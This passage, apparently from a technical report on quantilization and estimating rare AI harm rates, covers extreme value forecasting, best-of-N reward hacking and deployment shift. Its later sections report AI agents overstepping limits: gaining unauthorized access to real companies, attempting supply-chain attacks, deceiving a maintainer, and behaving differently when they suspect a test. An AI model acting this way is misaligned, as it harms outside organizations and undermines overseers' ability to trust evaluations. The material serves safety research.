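The methods so far estimate the probability of an event that the evaluator may never have seen. Jones and colleagues instead measure how close each test prompt comes to causing harm, then forecast how much closer the worst prompt in a much larger set will come.

A prompt's elicitation probability is the chance that a random reply to it shows the behaviour in question. For a quantilizer, this is the base harm rate in that context. A prompt with a probability of one in a million will almost certainly pass an ordinary test, but its probability is still informative.

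The forecast uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples. One of its main theorems says that, under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the largest value approaches one of three shapes. The researchers assume that the right shape here is the Gumbel distribution. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

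which rises with p. If the assumption holds, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above ψ is close to a straight line in the tail, aψ + b, with a negative. Setting that share to 1/n gives the score that about one prompt in n exceeds:

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a.

The evaluator fits the line to the ten highest scores in the test, extends it to the number of prompts expected in use, and converts the result back into a probability.

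Suppose the most dangerous 1% of 1,000 test prompts have an elicitation probability of at least one in 10^6, and the most dangerous 0.1% have at least one in 10^4. The exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4, when the prompts become ten times rarer. If this pattern continues, the next two tenfold steps will reduce it to 2.67 and then 1.78. The worst of 10,000 prompts would then elicit harm about 0.2% of the time, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7% of the time. A quantilizer at q = 0.01 gives no useful guarantee for that last prompt, because its upper bound on the probability of harm, 1.7% divided by 0.01, is more than 1.

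In the main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, meant to obtain information about making or handling the substance. To save computation, the researchers mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer or of a keyword within it. They tested the forecast of the worst prompt on two of Anthropic's Claude models and on versions of the same models without safety training. They compared their method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

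| What they forecast | Prompts in the test | Prompts in use | Average error, extreme value method | Average error, simpler method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability for the worst prompt | 100 to 1,000 | 10,000 to 90,000 | about 50-fold | about 230-fold |
| Share of prompts above a chosen probability | 100 to 1,000 | up to 100,000 | about 6-fold | about 4,500-fold |
| Chance of at least one harmful reply | 1,000 | 10,000 to 500,000 | about 20-fold | about 330-fold |

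The errors here are averages on a logarithmic scale. For the worst prompt, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the 50-fold average, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Forecasts were more accurate in larger tests. When 900 prompts were used to forecast for 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

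The researchers also used a more realistic measure, whether a sampled reply contained the keyword anywhere. On 10,000 prompts per substance, the average error in forecasting the worst prompt was only about 1.5-fold. Elicitation probabilities were higher in that experiment, which leaves less room for large relative errors.

A separate experiment looked at power-seeking, avoiding shutdown, and a model copying its own weights or other important information elsewhere. Instead of writing attacks, the researchers had a model generate 100,000 system prompts, the instructions a developer gives a model before a user arrives, for ordinary jobs in fields such as sales and medicine. They then measured how likely the model was to choose the bad answer to multiple-choice questions. When no tested system prompt made the bad answer more likely than the good one, the method's forecasts of how many would do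 so in a larger set were off by a factor of about 11 on average, compared with about 13,000 for the simpler method.

All of these forecasts assume that the test prompts and the prompts in use come from the same distribution, and that the line fitted to ten points continues beyond them. If one prompt in 50,000 contained a phrase that always made the base do harm, a test of 1,000 prompts would have a 2% chance of including such a prompt. Without one, the ten highest scores would not reflect the risk. The chance of at least one such prompt among 90,000 would be 83%. The largest forecast in these experiments was for 500,000 prompts. The researchers expect that their method could extend to billions, but nobody has checked a forecast at that scale.

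### Calculating a probability from the weights

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center have since developed the layer-by-layer approach much further for a simpler kind of network. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for estimating a network's average output without running any inputs through it. Its first author is Wilson Wu, not Gabriel Wu, but Jacob Hilton worked on both this paper and Gabriel Wu's.

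The networks are untrained multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then applies a simple function to each number in the result. Each number in the network's input is drawn at random from a bell curve.

The method, cumulant propagation, describes the activations at each layer by their cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the averages, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Those of third order and above are zero for a bell curve, so they measure how far the activations depart from one. The method starts with the cumulants of the input and updates them layer by layer. The effect of multiplying by the weights is easy to calculate exactly. The method approximates the effect of the simple function with a series and drops the smaller terms.

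An evaluator can choose the highest order K to track. Tracking more orders takes more computing, but in a wide enough network the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^K, where n is the width, the number of values in each layer. The researchers prove that when the number of layers is fixed and the network is wide enough, the best version needs about 1/n as much computing as sampling to reach the same error. The proof covers simple polynomial functions, but the experiments mostly used ReLU, a common function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

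At a width of 256, the best versions had errors around 1,000 times smaller than sampling with the same number of arithmetic operations for networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller for networks with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but the current code spends most of its running time on steps that this count hardly includes.

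Wu and colleagues tested how well several methods estimate the probability of rare events, using 205 random networks with four hidden layers and a width of 256. The event was one output exceeding 3. With a budget equal to 5,695 samples, plain sampling is worse than guessing zero for events rarer than one in 5,695. Cumulant propagation had a relative error below 30% for events with a probability of about one in 570,000, and it outperformed the other methods until events were nearly as rare as one in 57 million.

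A network's weights can therefore be used to estimate the probability of an event that sampling would almost never produce, but the guarantees apply only to random networks. The researchers also used their estimates to train a network of width 8 to copy a random one of width 16. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because training makes the weights less random. They expect that a method for trained networks would have to separate the structure created by training from the remaining randomness, and would probably need a record of the training.

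Wu and colleagues also make what they call a bold conjecture that reasoning from the weights can match any other way of estimating, provided the evaluator knows how training selected the weights. If they are right, someone could, for example, estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play.

### From test beds to an agent

| Work | System | Inputs | Rare event |
|---|---|---|---|
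| Wu and Hilton; Parulekar and Liu | Trained transformers with one to four layers | Up to 34 tokens, each picked independently | One token has the highest logit |
| Jones and colleagues | Claude models | Prompts written by another model | A specific answer, a keyword or a multiple-choice answer |
| Wu and colleagues | Untrained networks of width 256 | Random numbers | One output exceeds 3 |

The studies in the first and third rows estimate probabilities close to those a quantilizer needs, but in systems that do nothing useful. The second uses models that people actually used, but its forecasts concern prompts for a set purpose and behaviours simple enough to check automatically. None of them estimates the probability that an agent will do harm over a long series of actions. Wu and Hilton point out that developers could block a single token that worried them, and that the harm developers fear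 involves long outputs and plans that the model carries out in the world.

Importance sampling over inputs is difficult for a trading agent because it needs the probability of each market morning, which nobody can write down. Wu and Hilton suggest using a generative model as the input distribution. This would provide probabilities, but the estimated harm rate would be for mornings the model generates rather than real ones.

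The rare event also needs an exact definition, which can be based on another model's judgment. In an example from Wu and Hilton, a program counts as buggy if GPT-4 answers yes when asked whether it contains any bugs. ARC treats the judge and the agent as one large network, so that a method for estimating rare outputs would apply to the combination.

ARC would build this judge, which it calls a catastrophe detector, from a weaker AI system that the designers trust. The detector would have more time to think than the agent and could question the agent, run experiments to check its claims, and flag anything the detector didn't understand. If the detector caught only a small share of the catastrophic actions, the estimate would be too low but might still reveal a deceptive agent. If it could never recognize certain catastrophic actions, and the agent knew which ones, even a perfect estimate of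 the detector's alarm rate could be zero for an agent that planned to cause a catastrophe.

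## Experiments on selecting the top of a base distribution

Experiments can show how close real scores come to the worst case behind the quantilizer's bound, in which all of the base distribution's harm lands in the top fraction q of actions. They can do this by measuring the harm ratio, which is the harm rate among selected actions divided by the base harm rate, γ(H). This ratio can't exceed 1/q. It also can't exceed 1/γ(H), because no harm rate is above 100%. For example, if one base action in ten is harmful, selection can make harm at most ten times as common.

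### Plotting harm against the quantile

A single set of base samples, judged for harm and ranked by proxy utility, gives an estimated harm rate for the top q fraction at any q. The harm ratio is this rate divided by the rate in the whole sample. If the ratio rises as q shrinks, harmful samples are concentrated among those with the highest proxy utility.

In this invented example, a trading firm labels 100,000 actions and finds 200 harmful ones, a base harm rate of 0.2%. The intervals treat this rate as exactly known.

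| Quantile | Actions in the top slice | Harmful | Harm ratio | 95% interval | Highest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 60 | 3 | 2.3 to 3.9 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 15 | 7.5 | 4.2 to 12 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 3 | 15 | 3 to 43 | 500 |
| 0.0001 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 154 | 500 |

Harmful actions are clearly concentrated at the top here, but the last row is nearly useless because finding no harm in ten actions is consistent with a wide range of harm rates. A firm that plans to use q = 0.0001 would learn very little about its quantilizer from 100,000 labels.

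The firm could use its labels better by drawing 10 million actions and labelling only some of them. The top 0.01% would contain 1,000 actions. The judge can label all of those, plus 5,000 chosen at random from each of the four bands between the quantiles in the table and q = 1. Weighting each band's harm rate by its share of the base estimates the overall harm rate. This takes 100 times as many draws but only about 21,000 labels.

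Neither plan works if the base harm rate is one in 100 million, because the sample would probably contain no harmful actions. Experimenters have therefore studied failures common enough to count, such as wrong answers, lost games and unsafe replies to provocative requests.

### Carey's three games

Carey ran the best-known test of quantilization itself, using three standard simulated tasks whose reward he changed to capture only part of what the designer wanted. He then collected trajectories, which are records of human players' complete attempts.

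| Task | Proxy reward | True goal | Human trajectories | Top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Being far to the right at each moment | Reaching the finish quickly | 901 | 9 |
| Hopper | Leaning forward at the ankle | Staying up and moving forward | 3,835 | 38 |
| Video Pinball | The game's own score | The score, minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers | 380 | 4 |

For each quantile, Carey kept the trajectories with the highest proxy reward and trained a neural network to imitate them. The paper's methods section gives quantiles from 0.125 to 0.5, but its results cover 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01. He trained each quantilizer with five random seeds and compared it with two baselines: a network that imitated all the trajectories, and a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the proxy reward.

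The optimizers gamed all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish, the hopper leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball where it would bounce forever. The quantilizers got a higher true reward than the optimizers every time.

The quantilizers did much less well against plain imitation. In Hopper, the 0.01-quantilizer was substantially better than the imitator, while larger quantiles added little. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers were somewhat worse than the imitator. The paper's abstract says that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks", but this is true only when the baselines are the optimizers.

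Hopper suits quantilization because people who leaned further forward also tended to hop better, so those with the highest proxy reward also did better by the true measure. In theory, Video Pinball should have been the best case because it is the only one of the three where the hidden reward has an upper limit, which Carey's guarantee requires.

Approximation error probably explains much of this. Carey notes that his quantilizers had only samples from the base distribution and that the trained network approximated the top slice of those samples. The guarantee would cover an agent that picked one of the top four pinball games and replayed it. A network trained on those four games must generalize to positions they never reached, where the probability of an action may exceed 1/q times its probability under the human players.

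The proxy rewards support this explanation. In Mountain Car and Hopper, the quantilizers earned more proxy reward as q shrank. Video Pinball showed no clear trend, although Carey had chosen the games for their high scores. A network that reproduced those games would have scored higher, so the pinball results are weak evidence about whether harm is concentrated in the top q fraction. None of the experiments gives a harm ratio, because they compare the total reward of trained agents.

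An earlier test avoided the problem of learning from people. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), the analysis by Everitt and colleagues that Carey builds on, used a small grid with one, two or four good tiles, each worth 0.9, and one corrupt tile that displayed a reward of 1 but was worth nothing. An ordinary learning agent collected a high displayed reward but little true reward. A quantilizing agent collected a similar displayed reward and much more true reward, but its results varied much more from run to run. We would expect this variation, because an agent that chose evenly among the high-reward tiles would land on the corrupt one a fifth of the time with four good tiles and half the time with one.

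### Best-of-N as a quantilizer with a random quantile

Experiments on language models mostly use best-of-N sampling. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, give a formula that relates it to the base. If u is an output's percentile by proxy score, from 0 to 1, best-of-N makes that output

N·u^(N−1)

times as likely as it is under the base. The factor reaches its cap of N only at the very top, while a quantilizer with q = 1/N applies the same cap to everything in its top slice. With N = 100, an output at the 99th percentile becomes 37 times as likely, and one at the 95th percentile becomes slightly less likely than before.

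Best-of-N sampling is exactly equivalent to a quantilizer with a random quantile q, where q is the share of the base distribution that scores above the second-best output. Given the second-best score, the winner is a random draw from that share. The average of q is 2/(N + 1), or about 2% for N = 100, and the average of 1/q is exactly N. A graph of harm against N is therefore a smoothed version of the graph of harm against q, so evidence about one applies to the other.

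### When more samples make the answer worse

In a study of learned reward models, Gao and colleagues (2023) found that choosing by a flawed score can first raise true quality and then lower it. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) reports a similar problem, with accuracy falling as N grows while the score stays high.

Accuracy can fall sharply when a reward model picks from many answers. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, a small Llama model wrote up to 512 answers to each question and a reward model picked one. On grade-school maths problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 answers. On a harder set of reasoning questions, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. The researchers then ignored the reward model's score and picked the answer that looked most typical of the Llama model's output. This gave 22.1% on the harder set with 512 answers, so many of the bad answers that the reward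 model scored highest must have been unusual ones.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain the rise and fall as a contest between the best-scoring correct answer and the best-scoring wrong one. Suppose both kinds of answer have bell-curve scores, and correct answers have the higher average. With a few samples, the higher average wins. With many, the group with the wider spread wins, because it produces the more extreme scores. If wrong answers have the wider spread, the two maxima draw level at roughly

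N* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)],

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for correct (c) and wrong (w) answers.

The crossing point is very sensitive to the standard deviations of the scores. Say correct answers score one point higher on average than wrong ones and have a standard deviation of 1. If wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.3, the crossing comes at about 260 samples, but if theirs is 1.2, it comes at about 270,000. A quantilizer might therefore improve steadily as q falls to 0.001 and then get worse, and an evaluator would need very precise estimates of both standard deviations to predict this.

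Yano and colleagues tested the theory on 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs, scored by several reward models. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. This is the best evidence so far that errors are concentrated at the very top of a learned score, even when the score is good on average.

Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that would make testing easier. It says that for any bounded true reward, the average true reward either keeps moving in one direction as N grows or reverses direction exactly once. This seems too strong. Suppose the harmful outputs are those between the top 10% and the top 1% by score, plus those in the top 0.01%. Best-of-N then does harm 9% of the time at N = 1, 71% at N = 25, 6% at N = 400 and 63% at N = 10,000. The harm rate reverses direction twice, and an evaluator who stopped at N = 400 would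 conclude that harm was disappearing.

Sriraman and Block (2026) dispute that these results count against best-of-N. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, they argue that average true reward may mean little in practice, and instead judge methods by win-rate, which is based on pairwise comparisons of responses. They prove that a properly tuned best-of-N is optimal by this measure under mild conditions. For a safety test, though, win-rate has the same weakness as a harm rate. A system that gives the better answer 99 times in 100 has a win-rate of 99%, even if its other answer is ruinous.

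### Measured harm ratios

Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) measured harm directly in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*. They sampled 256 replies from Qwen2.5-7B to each of 714 harmful requests. A safety model removed the replies it considered unsafe, a reward model picked the best of the rest, and a separate classifier judged whether the chosen reply was safe.

With the reward model Beaver, the share of unsafe choices rose from 9.1% at N = 1 to 13.4% at N = 256. With another, Skywork, it fell to 6.8%, although the replies, the filter and the safety labels were the same. Wachi and colleagues separated two causes of unsafe choices. At N = 256, under either reward model, every reply that passed the filter was unsafe in 1.6% of cases. In another 11.7% of cases for Beaver and 5.3% for Skywork, a safe reply passed the filter but an unsafe one scored higher. So a developer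 who changes the proxy utility can't assume that the old harm ratio still holds.

They also simulated a bad case in which unsafe outputs were rare and had much larger scoring errors than safe ones. Unsafe outputs made up 2.3% of choices at N = 1 and 99.96% at N = 8,192.

The robot experiments in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering* cover 60 simulated handling tasks. A program predicted the result of each candidate movement and scored it for progress and safety, and the researchers added errors to its predictions. Across all tasks, the share of attempts that broke a safety rule fell from 10.3% to 9.1% as N rose from 1 to 75, compared with a fall to 4.5% when the predictions were accurate.

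| Experiment | N | Harm rate at N = 1 | Harm rate after selection | Harm ratio | Highest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachi and colleagues, Beaver | 256 | 9.1% | 13.4% | 1.5 | 11 |
| Wachi and colleagues, Skywork | 256 | 9.1% | 6.8% | 0.7 | 11 |
| Wachi and colleagues, simulation | 8,192 | 2.3% | 99.96% | 43 | 43 |
| Robots, flawed predictions | 75 | 10.3% | 9.1% | 0.9 | 10 |
| Robots, accurate predictions | 75 | 10.3% | 4.5% | 0.4 | 10 |

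The ratios are close to 1 except in the simulation, which its designers built to fail. There are several reasons to doubt that ratios are close to 1 in general. If they were, the factor of 1/q would be far too pessimistic.

First, the base harm rates are about 10%, so the ratio could not exceed about 11. A harm with a base rate of one in a million could become 256 times as common at N = 256, but these experiments can't show whether it would.

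The figures are also averages, which can hide large increases on some requests. If a few requests nearly always draw unsafe replies, selection can hardly raise their harm rate, and they keep the average ratio close to 1 even if harm multiplies on the other requests. The robot results also vary between tasks. In one group of human-safety tasks, violations rose from 5 in 50 attempts at N = 30 to 9 in 50 at N = 75, but the researchers chose this group because it showed the effect strongly, and the counts are small.

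The effect of selection also depends on the kind of harm. Where the robots' scoring program had saved all 75 candidates at each decision, the researchers could replay the choice with fewer. When choosing only among movements it predicted to be safe, the program selected an unsafe one 95 times with 5 candidates and 161 times with 75. Selection made the violations the program could predict rarer and those it couldn't predict more common. A single base rate that combines blunders and manipulation can be misleading for the same reason.

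The robots also selected a new movement after every five control steps, up to 40 times per attempt. As with the trader who enlarges a position ten times in a row, N limits the harm ratio of each choice but not of the whole attempt.

None of these experiments measured the harm ratio for harms as rare as the ones that concern designers, or for an agent choosing among complete long plans. Quantilization is meant to address the risk that some plans score well because they are harmful, as when a trader profits from a crash he caused. The harms in these experiments, such as wrong answers and bumped obstacles, are mostly not the reason an action scores well.

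### When the base is a learned imitation

A harm ratio compares the quantilizer with its base, which in practice is usually a model of human behaviour. If the model gives a harmful action more probability than people do, the quantilizer can stay within a factor of 1/q of the model and still be far more dangerous than people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that this will happen in new situations.

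Imitation training heavily penalizes a model for giving too little probability to things people did, but only slightly for giving a little probability to things they never do. If human traders never forge signatures and the model forges one in 1,000 times, the model still fits the traders' records almost perfectly, but a quantilizer built on the model with q = 0.001 might forge a signature every time.

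The theoretical argument concerns an idealized imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how its human teachers behave and gives more weight to those with shorter programs.

1. Take any hypothesis about the teachers. Write a second one that agrees with it until some event E happens, and then pursues the highest possible score.
2. The second program needs extra instructions to recognize E and to search for a high score. If these take Δ (delta) bits, its starting weight is at least 1/2^Δ of the first one's.
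3. As long as E has never happened, the two hypotheses make identical predictions, so no amount of data can change their relative weight.
4. When E does happen, the imitator gives score-seeking behaviour a probability of at least about 1/2^Δ, even if no human would ever behave that way.

If the extra instructions take 20 bits, that probability is about one in a million. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could then seek the highest score in about one in 10,000 such situations, and one with q = 0.000001 could do so every time. Twenty bits would also be too few for a designer who, as in the earlier calculation, needs it to take 26.6 bits to single out harm.

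More training data helps very slowly because it only shortens the list of events that have never happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. They compare this with self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

They tested part of the argument on Mixtral, a language model trained only to predict text. An agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. The agent earned more reward for student replies that a sentiment model rated as more positive. They kept the agent close to ordinary text by limiting its total Kullback–Leibler divergence from Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats per conversation (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

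The agent learned to send empty replies. The student then tended to send empty replies too, which the sentiment model scored as neutral, worth half the maximum reward. The agent used most of its budget on its first few empty replies, after which further empty replies were likely under Mixtral itself. With a 20-nat budget, it also learned to drop the blank lines between turns, which made room for more replies. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it preferred the teacher played by plain Mixtral to the one played by the 10-nat agent 85% of the time, and to the one played by the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

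A quantilizer diverges from its base by about 10 nats when q is 1 in 22,000 and by about 20 nats when q is about 1 in 485 million, so the budgets correspond to very small quantiles. The comparison isn't exact, because a quantilizer limits the probability of every conversation, while the agent's budget limits only an average.

Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who keeps saying nothing, and they conclude that the agent had moved further from human behaviour than from Mixtral. Their doubt is a guess about Mixtral's training data, and it could be wrong if that data contains many broken transcripts. Silence was a simple strategy that was still possible under Mixtral, which fits their argument, but it was rude rather than dangerous. They acknowledge that current models are too weak to test the theory directly.

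This result means an evaluator can't use human records in place of samples from the model. Sampling the model reveals any excess probability it gives to harm, but only in the situations the evaluator tests, and event E is by definition one that nobody has seen.

Cohen and colleagues propose a different kind of imitator, which keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the teachers and gives each action the lowest probability that any hypothesis assigns to it. The probabilities then add up to less than one, and the imitator uses the remainder as its probability of asking a person for help. If the true description of the teachers is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the teachers would. A quantilizer built on it would then make no action more than 1/q times as likely as the teachers would, provided it also asked for help instead of scaling the probabilities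 back up. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate the set, but they are reluctant to rely on this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers all the hypotheses that matter.

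## When the deployment context changes

The unprecedented event in Cohen and colleagues' argument is the extreme case of a common problem called deployment shift, in which an evaluator measures the base harm rate in one mix of contexts and the agent then works in a different mix. Even a small shift can invalidate the result of a very careful test.

### How much harm a shift can add

Let h(x) be the base harm rate in context x, and d(x) the share of the test that came from that context. The tested harm rate is an average:

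p = Σ d(x)·h(x), summed over all contexts.

In use, each context has a new share d′(x), and the rate becomes p′ = Σ d′(x)·h(x). If no context becomes more than w times as frequent, then d′(x) is at most w·d(x) for every context. Harm rates can't be negative, so

p′ ≤ w·p.

The same limit applied to red-team attempts made under a fixed rule. Selection can multiply the harm rate by up to 1/q, so the quantilizer's harm rate in deployment is at most w·p/q.

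A large w doesn't require an exotic change in context. If one morning in 1,000 was chaotic during the test and one in 20 is chaotic during a financial crisis, w is 50. With q = 0.01, the agent could do harm up to 5,000 times as often as the base did in the test. A designer who tolerates one in a million would need a base harm rate of 2 in 10 billion in the test, instead of the one in 100 million needed if the context hadn't changed.

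If a context never came up in the test, d(x) is zero and no value of w is large enough, so there is no bound at all. Suppose an evaluator has shown that a base's harm rate is one in 100 million. In use, 1% of contexts are of a kind that the test never included, and in those the base does harm once in 1,000 actions. The average is now

0.99 × 0.00000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00001,

or about one in 100,000. At q = 0.01, the ceiling on the quantilizer's harm rate rises from one in a million to about one in 1,000. For an agent that makes 1,000 decisions a day, that is the difference between one harmful action in nearly three years and one every day.

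More testing in the old contexts wouldn't help, because they now account for only a thousandth of the harm. Even if only one decision in 100,000 came from the new contexts, they would add as much harm as all the old contexts combined.

### Four sources of shift

| Source of the shift | What changes in the sum | Assumption of the test that fails | Does the bound w·p hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different users or tasks | The shares d(x) | The test contexts represent the contexts in use | Yes, if the test covered every context |
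| A changed world | The harm an action does, and so h(x) | Actions that the judge passed stay harmless | No, even if w = 1 |
| The agent's own earlier actions | The shares d(x), because of the selection | Contexts don't depend on the quantilizer | Only if w allows for the selection |
| A base that can tell a test from real use | The base's behaviour, and so h(x) | The base acts in use as it did in the test | No |

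A firm that tested its trading model on shares might license it to a fund that trades oil. If the test included some oil trades, w is defined and the bound holds. But seemingly minor differences can have large effects. Rewording a request changed Angell and colleagues' estimates by several orders of magnitude.

Anthropic found a similar sensitivity after four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems while solving security exercises. In one incident, Opus 4.7 wrongly assumed that a real company was part of the exercise. The model acted against the company in about 69% of replays of the transcript. Adding a record that showed the company had existed for years barely changed the rate (67%). A notice on the company's system forbidding access reduced it to 23%, and a note from the operator reduced it to zero.

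Anthropic had not expected misbehaviour this severe from its pre-release tests. None of the security exercises had combined a task that had no permitted solution with mixed signals about whether the environment was real. The company had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with extra training on accepting that a task is blocked. The version without the extra training scored slightly worse on average over the tested contexts, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic chose that version because employees found it more usable. The company now considers this a mistake that probably made the model more misaligned.

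An action can become harmful when the world changes, even if the contexts stay the same. Suppose a judge labels the price-gap trade in the trading table harmless, and the exchanges then link their systems so that the same trade spreads failures from one to the other. The base harm rate rises by four percentage points, and the 0.1-quantilizer makes the trade on 40% of mornings. Comparing old and new contexts would not detect the change, because the mornings look the same and the base distribution behaves as it did before.

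In the Claude incidents, testers had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. An attack that would have been harmless in a sealed exercise could therefore damage a real company. Evaluators can reuse old samples in this case by having a judge who knows what has changed reassess the stored actions. They need new samples only if the base distribution has also changed.

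An agent's own choices also affect which contexts it meets. A situation that follows one quantilized choice can be up to 1/q times as common as it is under the base distribution, so w can reach 1/q at the second choice, raising the ceiling on the probability of a dangerous action there to p/q². If p is one in 100 million and q is 0.01, that ceiling is one in 10,000. It keeps rising in longer tasks, as it did for the trader who enlarged a position ten times.

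One agent's actions can also change other agents' contexts. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, ran a security exercise many times with several models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. Testing each agent in isolation would not produce that situation.

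Some of these self-made contexts are very dangerous. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari) describes an experiment in which Anthropic replayed one of AISI's transcripts from a particular point. Mythos 5 started the attack on an outside software project in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. An evaluator who tested only the opening of the task would not discover this rate.

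### When the base recognizes a test

If the base behaves differently under test, the measured rate is no longer a reliable estimate of the real one. Real use always includes some details that a test lacks, such as a working network or natural messages from users. If the base's behavior depends on those details, the test effectively contained none of the real contexts, so w doesn't exist.

Suppose the base detects that it is being tested in all but a fraction u of the test contexts, and does no harm when it detects a test. The measured harm rate is then u times the real one, and the zero-failure bound weakens from 3/n to 3/(un). If the base detects nine tests in ten, 300 million harmless draws support an upper bound of one in 10 million instead of one in 100 million. If it detects every test, the draws give no bound on the real harm rate.

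An evaluator can't easily measure u. Researchers usually read the model's written reasoning and count how often it mentions being in a test, but Anthropic warns that models don't always write down everything that affects their behaviour.

Evidence from 2026 also shows that evaluation awareness can push the measured rate in either direction. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied AISI's July incident using simulated copies. In their experiments, one of Anthropic's newer models, Opus 5.5, never went through with the attack. After reading its reasoning, they attributed part of the improvement to the model noticing more often that someone might be evaluating its alignment, which generally led models not to attack. Testing such a model underestimates its harm rate.

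In Anthropic's simulations, every time a model took a severely harmful action, its reasoning treated some part of the situation as fake. In 76% of Mythos 5's harmful runs, the model treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted the infrastructure as real but took the people for bots or actors. If a model misbehaves only because it has correctly worked out that nobody can get hurt, the test overestimates the harm rate.

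But Mythos 5 had made the same claim on the real internet, where it was false. Anthropic suggests that because many of its training environments are simulations, its models may tend to conclude that they are in one whenever they are unsure. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend counting misbehaviour in a simulation as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions the simulation. This is sensible for a base distribution, where underestimating harm is more dangerous than overestimating it.

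XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organizations disagree about whether newer models did better because of training or because they were aware of being evaluated. Anthropic has some evidence for training, since adding more training environments that teach models to respect limits reduced biased reasoning in a separate test. Both explanations could be partly right, and a designer would need to know how much each contributed, because only the improvement from training is certain to carry over to real use.

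Asking a model what it would do cannot replace observing what it does. Järviniemi and colleagues stopped the incident transcript just before a harmful step and added evidence that the target was a real person outside the exercise. With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more than half the time, when asked, that continuing would be harmful and out of scope. With 16, it still continued in every sample when allowed to proceed with the task. After they added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 samples (12%, 95% interval 3% to 31%). Six of the seven models they tested frequently attacked in situations where the models had said that attacking would harm real people, although for three of the six, the gap between statements and behavior was unclear when the question was worded differently.

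Evaluators have tried to make tests harder to recognize by starting from real contexts. OpenAI's method continues real ChatGPT conversations, and agents can be tested by replaying a transcript from a real incident. Models can still recognize these tests, because a long task needs an environment that responds, and another model usually has to simulate it. Anthropic acknowledges that human messages in its simulations read as though a language model wrote them. Järviniemi and colleagues excluded OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from their replay experiments because it showed too much awareness of the simulation for them to trust the results.

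### How often agents acted without permission

AISI ran seven models 122 times in total in its July exercise, which was not a simulation. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and deceive its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

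The conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous security work. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet in this way.

Later reports describe simulated tests. Anthropic built an exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope, and an automated auditor tried to draw out misbehaviour. It counted runs with at least one severely harmful action. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), published on 28 September, describes tests of OpenAI's models, again with the filters off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the rates of completed attacks.

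| Test | Model | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July, live internet | All seven models | 8.2% (10 of 122) | 4% to 15% |
| | Mythos 5 | 21% (9 of 43) | 10% to 36% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.9% (1 of 35) | 0.1% to 15% |
| | The other five models | 0 of 44 | 0 to 8% |
| Anthropic, simulated | Mythos 5 | 82% | 75% to 88% |
| | Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 25% to 41% |
| | Opus 5 | 31% | 23% to 39% |
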